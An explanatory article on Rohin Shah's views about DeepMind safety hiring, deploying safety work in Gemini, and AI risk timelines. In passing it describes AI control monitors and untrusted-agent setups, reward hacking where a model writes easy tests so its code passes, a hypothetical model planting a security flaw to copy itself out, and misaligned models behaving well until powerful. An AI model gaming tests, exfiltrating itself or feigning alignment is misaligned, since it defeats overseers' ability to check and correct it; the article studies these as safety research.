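Shah's own team now finds it harder to get its ideas into Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, than to choose what to work on. In an interview with Wiblin on 4 December 2025, which 80,000 Hours published on 2 June 2026, Shah said that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do.

Google has to produce one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run it on one serving system. The model must follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements. These all depend on the same weights, so a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. For example, if the safety team writes conversations to teach Gemini to refuse help with weapons, training on them might make Gemini worse at something unrelated. Shah says this sometimes happens with new data,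 and then the team can't use the data even if it fixed the original problem.

Every safety change needs a lot of checking, so DeepMind can make only a few at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, because engineers can aim them at particular prompts without changing the model's weights, but they can't solve every problem. Shah thinks outsiders often mistake the small number of changes for hostility. He advises them to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than as adversaries, though he considers "well motivated but can only do a few things" more accurate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that ignores their proposal is busy or apathetic.

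### Who the team wants to hire

Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had come to need more people who are happy to "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than search for the ideal method and write a paper about it. This means more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

AI control means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Shah expects DeepMind to rely on it in the medium term when arguing that Gemini is safe to use inside the company. He wants to treat an AI agent as an untrusted insider. The agent would have its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's, start with few permissions, and justify each request for more in writing. A monitor would read its reasoning and flag anything suspicious for people to audit. If the agent had lied, its written justifications would help them show that afterwards. Shah thinks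 the monitor will be relatively easy to build because it is fairly standard machine learning. The infrastructure around it is harder, and DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to work on it when he spoke.

Shah still wants conceptual ability, research taste and ML engineering. Someone who builds a monitor has to check that it works, which means designing a good evaluation and not tuning the monitor so closely to it that the monitor fails everywhere else. DeepMind has also kept its research groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists teams for interpretability and amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), as well as for risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control.

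Shah had described a different shortage two and a half years earlier, in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Wiblin asked whether a lab could put thousands of people to work on safety. Shah said it could for tasks such as rating a model's answers, but that research was harder to scale up because it needed people who could lead projects or build a team. He said DeepMind would be "extremely excited" to hire such people. The two answers can both be true, because a team can be short of leads and even shorter of implementers, but Shah said in 2025 that the balance had shifted.

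In 2023, Shah was already worried about whether labs would adopt good alignment techniques. He thought a lab could plausibly build a dangerous system with a poor technique when the right experts could have told it about a cheaper and better one, and he expected most of his impact to come from advising DeepMind on this. By 2025, he thought more of the difficulty lay in the engineering that follows such advice.

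Applicants may not see many adverts for jobs on Shah's team. He said DeepMind was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and that his team was less likely to hold open calls because it had received so many AI-assisted applications. The previous year, the team had included a question meant to catch AI applicants, but it also caught about 5% of the humans. He offered an expression-of-interest form instead, so the team could email people when new roles opened.

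### Advice to researchers outside the companies

Shah also advises researchers who work elsewhere and hope a company will use their results soon. Much of this advice comes from his talk "How to theorize so empiricists will listen", which he says could equally have been about getting companies to listen. His simplest suggestion is to ask someone at the company before starting, which he says surprisingly many people don't do. He gets too much email to reply to much of it himself, but he thinks the people who report to him would be more willing to talk.

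Shah advises researchers to first find out whether the company cares about the problem. His example is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. For a while, people cited them as proof that companies couldn't align their models, but DeepMind hadn't tried to stop them because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. DeepMind now thinks they are, and Shah says it will definitely use research on defences. The example also shows a weakness in the test, which would have ruled out starting on jailbreak defences two years early, even though that work would have been useful when DeepMind changed its mind.

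The work should then offer either a solution or a way to measure something. Shah thinks research that only improves understanding is worthwhile, but he doesn't expect busy companies to use it unless it concerns one of their core problems. He was cautious about theory in 2023 too, when he told Wiblin and Harris that most conceptual arguments should change people's minds only a little.

Besides showing that a solution works, researchers should estimate how much computation it needs, how long it makes users wait, and how many teams would have to cooperate. A method that reads a model's internals and changes the software around the model involves several teams. A monitor that runs while the model works and alerts someone is much easier to add. Datasets are fairly easy to add too, and Shah would find one compelling if it improved a safety measure without harming the three most obvious other measures.

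He also tells researchers to use the simplest method that works. Academia rewards novelty, so researchers often put more effort into their own method than into the ordinary one they compare it with. This makes the new method look better than it is. A company that has to maintain the result would rather know whether the ordinary method was good enough.

DeepMind's own research also has to meet these conditions. Shah described one of its papers, on MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which addresses reward hacking, where a model scores well without properly doing its task. Suppose a model must write tests for a program and then write the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning it can learn to write easy tests, because the reward it gets when the program passes also reinforces writing them. Under MONA, an overseer judges the tests when the model writes them, based on how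 useful they are likely to be, and the later result doesn't affect that reward. The model gets no extra reward for easy tests that look worse to the overseer, even if the overseer would never have noticed that they were a way to make the program pass.

But MONA also stops the model from learning brilliant strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good, and it needs many more human judgements. Shah thought companies might plausibly use it once they trained models on tasks long enough for this kind of cheating to matter. Even a safety method that was developed inside the company and works in experiments may not be used in Gemini for a long time.

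Shah found Redwood Research's work on AI control more useful than any other outside research. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models. Redwood added a distinction between trusted models, which developers are confident aren't working against them, and untrusted models, which may be. It also showed how to compare the safety and usefulness of different ways of combining the two. This contribution was largely conceptual, so theorists can pass Shah's test if they give a company a better way to choose between options it was already considering.

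### Whether to join a company

Shah's case for joining DeepMind is that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" on the technical side of making AI systems safe. This is plausible, since they are the people who can change the models. But this claim is about the teams' total influence, and an applicant needs to know how much one more person would add. Shah also runs one of these teams, though he stressed that he was giving his own opinions, not Google's.

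A reader of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* objected to sending newcomers to such companies, worried that people who want to help with alignment end up contributing more to AI's capabilities. The reader thought it "very bad" to tell them to trust Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, the three leading developers, but thought Redwood seemed fine. The reader also asked whether Rogers-Smith meant the whole companies or only their safety teams, which matters because an engineer can trust a team without trusting the executives above it.

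The complaint was about Rogers-Smith's guide, not Shah's FAQ, although the passage copied from the FAQ names the same companies as employers. Shah has partly answered it in interviews. In 2025 a listener asked whether his team could veto a dangerous model, and he said that its role is advisory. He would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agreed, she would recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them both. Shah disliked the question because it implies that the company is an opponent. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. That is a good answer only if they will act on the information, which the critic doubts.

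Shah's account lends some support to the critic's other worry, about speeding up AI. He said in 2023 that alignment, or more broadly making models do good things and not bad things, had become something of a bottleneck to releasing useful products. If so, a safety team that does its job well also helps its company sell AI sooner. An applicant should count this as a drawback, though it doesn't make the work harmful overall.

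In 2023 Shah favoured a worldwide slowdown in AI development if someone could enforce it, but was less sure about any single company slowing. He also said a temporary pause might backfire, because safety researchers would lose time with the strongest models while better hardware and algorithms kept bringing dangerous systems closer. In 2025 he said the biggest obstacle to a global pause was disagreement about whether AI will take over, and that good evidence either way would do the most to resolve it. He thought the next step of scaling was still safe.

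A safety team is well placed to find such evidence. For example, an audit might catch a model planting a security flaw so it could later copy itself out of the company. Shah says such a finding would change his own mind a lot. But people outside the company would have to learn of it and believe it, which is one reason he wants independent auditors with real access to the companies.

### The two careers he would consider instead

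If Shah had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be work like AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that rates AI companies on how well they guard against catastrophic risks. Zach Stein-Perlman runs it and reads the companies' safety documents closely. Shah guesses that running it takes about half of Stein-Perlman's time. Shah isn't sure it is useful yet, but he hopes companies will come to accept such a scorecard as fair and compete to do well on it.

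He prefers this to asking companies for firm commitments, because companies can drop them later and because the best safety measures change, which could leave a company committed to a bad policy. For example, a few years ago many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. Shah would now rather filter much of it out, partly so that a misaligned model doesn't learn how people plan to catch it.

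His other choice is to speed up AI governance. If AI systems start doing AI research, he expects them to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research because the two kinds of work are so similar, provided that companies spend the computing power on alignment. Governance needs different skills, and governments may be slow to let AI help. Wiblin pointed out that some nonprofits already plan to use AI this way. Shah agreed but said that they were a small part of governance and that he didn't know what to do about the rest.

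In 2023 he was asked what he would work on if not AI, and he guessed biological or nuclear risks, so the new answer doesn't show a change of mind. It is also consistent with the FAQ, which sets governance aside to focus on technical work.

### How this compares with the FAQ

Shah told Wiblin in 2023 that he tried to keep the FAQ up to date, and encouraged listeners to read it. The table compares his later statements with the passage copied in 2022.

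| FAQ, as copied in 2022 | Later statement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Leads mainly choose projects and contributors mainly carry them out | The team needs more people to carry out obvious ideas (2025) | New circumstances |
| Contributors need moderate research taste | Implementers still need research taste (2025) | Unchanged |
| Aim for software engineering mainly if you have the skills or can gain them quickly | The team needs more software engineering relative to research (2025) | New circumstances |
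| PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere | More students can now do a PhD on safety itself (2023) | New circumstances |
| Theorists get little feedback from reality | Most conceptual arguments are weak evidence (2023) | Unchanged |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood employ empirical researchers | Company safety teams are a good place to work (2025) | A recommendation added to a list |

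Shah's later statements don't contradict the earlier text. In 2025 he said his team needed more software engineering skill, which an experienced engineer can supply much sooner than a beginner can. He didn't say that more beginners should become software engineers. He also didn't mention PhDs when describing whom he wanted to hire. In 2023 a listener had asked whether PhDs were worth less now that private companies had the best models. Shah answered that students now had better options, because Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had once been basically the only place to do a PhD on safety. He thought students could do good work on interpretability with small models, but that research on using AI to oversee other AI really benefits from the largest ones.

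### Whether his view of the risk has moved

In 2019 Shah gave AI Impacts an "extremely rough" estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future). He assumed that existing safety research would remain and that conscientious AI researchers would still fix the problems they noticed. He hadn't adjusted the estimate for other researchers' opinions, and it left out misuse and other dangers, so the remaining 10% wasn't his estimate of the total risk from AI.

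Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he said he had been thinking a lot about inner alignment, the problem that a model may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. He called it important but disliked how researchers had framed it. By 2023 he thought any estimate from 1% to 50% was justifiable for the chance of misalignment going badly, and said he had repeated his earlier numbers so often that they were no longer independent estimates. In 2025 he gave no number. He called catastrophic misalignment plausible but said no argument had convinced him to expect it by default.

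The 10% left over in 2019 falls within the 2023 range, although the two figures measure different things. His view seems to have changed little, and his willingness to put a number on it changed most.

His main reason has also lasted. In 2019 he expected AI to improve gradually, so that people would see smaller failures first and correct them. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more. In 2025 he still expected gradual progress, relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. He added that companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model that learns to cheat will probably learn to chase a quick score rather than spend years planning a takeover. He also expected people to be able to monitor models' written reasoning for another four or five years.

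One reader of the 2025 interview thought Shah should draw a gloomier conclusion from his premises. Shah says that today's models don't yet have the abilities that made him worry about misalignment, so success in aligning them is weak evidence about later ones. The reader inferred that AI may have to change fundamentally before it becomes dangerous, in which case much of today's alignment work may not apply to it. Another reader pointed to Shah's answer in the interview that his team plans three months to five years ahead, and that DeepMind could slow down or pause if it wasn't ready for what was coming.

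That answer works if the warning signs arrive gradually. Shah makes a good case that capabilities will grow gradually, but he also says that how "evil" a model is could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. He also grants that a misaligned model might behave well until it had the power to succeed. His plan therefore depends on tests that can detect bad motives in a new model, as well as on predicting its capabilities. He says developers should run such tests before release whenever their safety case depends on the model's motives.

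### How fast he expects AI to improve

In 2019, Shah told AI Impacts that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, though he was very uncertain. In 2025, he guessed that AI systems might need another decade to match human AI researchers. These estimates are for slightly different things, but they are close despite six years of rapid progress between them.

Shah thinks people often expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to come too early because they confuse better tools with more researchers. Software now does most of the circuit drawing that chip designers once did by hand, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate because each new idea was harder to find than the last. An AI system that only writes code is a tool like that software. One that has new ideas across all of AI research is more like an extra researcher, and a company can run many copies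 of it. To tell which is happening, Shah would watch for faster growth in a combined benchmark score that his team developed with the research group Epoch AI. When he spoke, the score had risen roughly linearly since 2020.

He also expected the first AI systems able to automate AI research to be expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than people, so the explosion would take years rather than months to get going.
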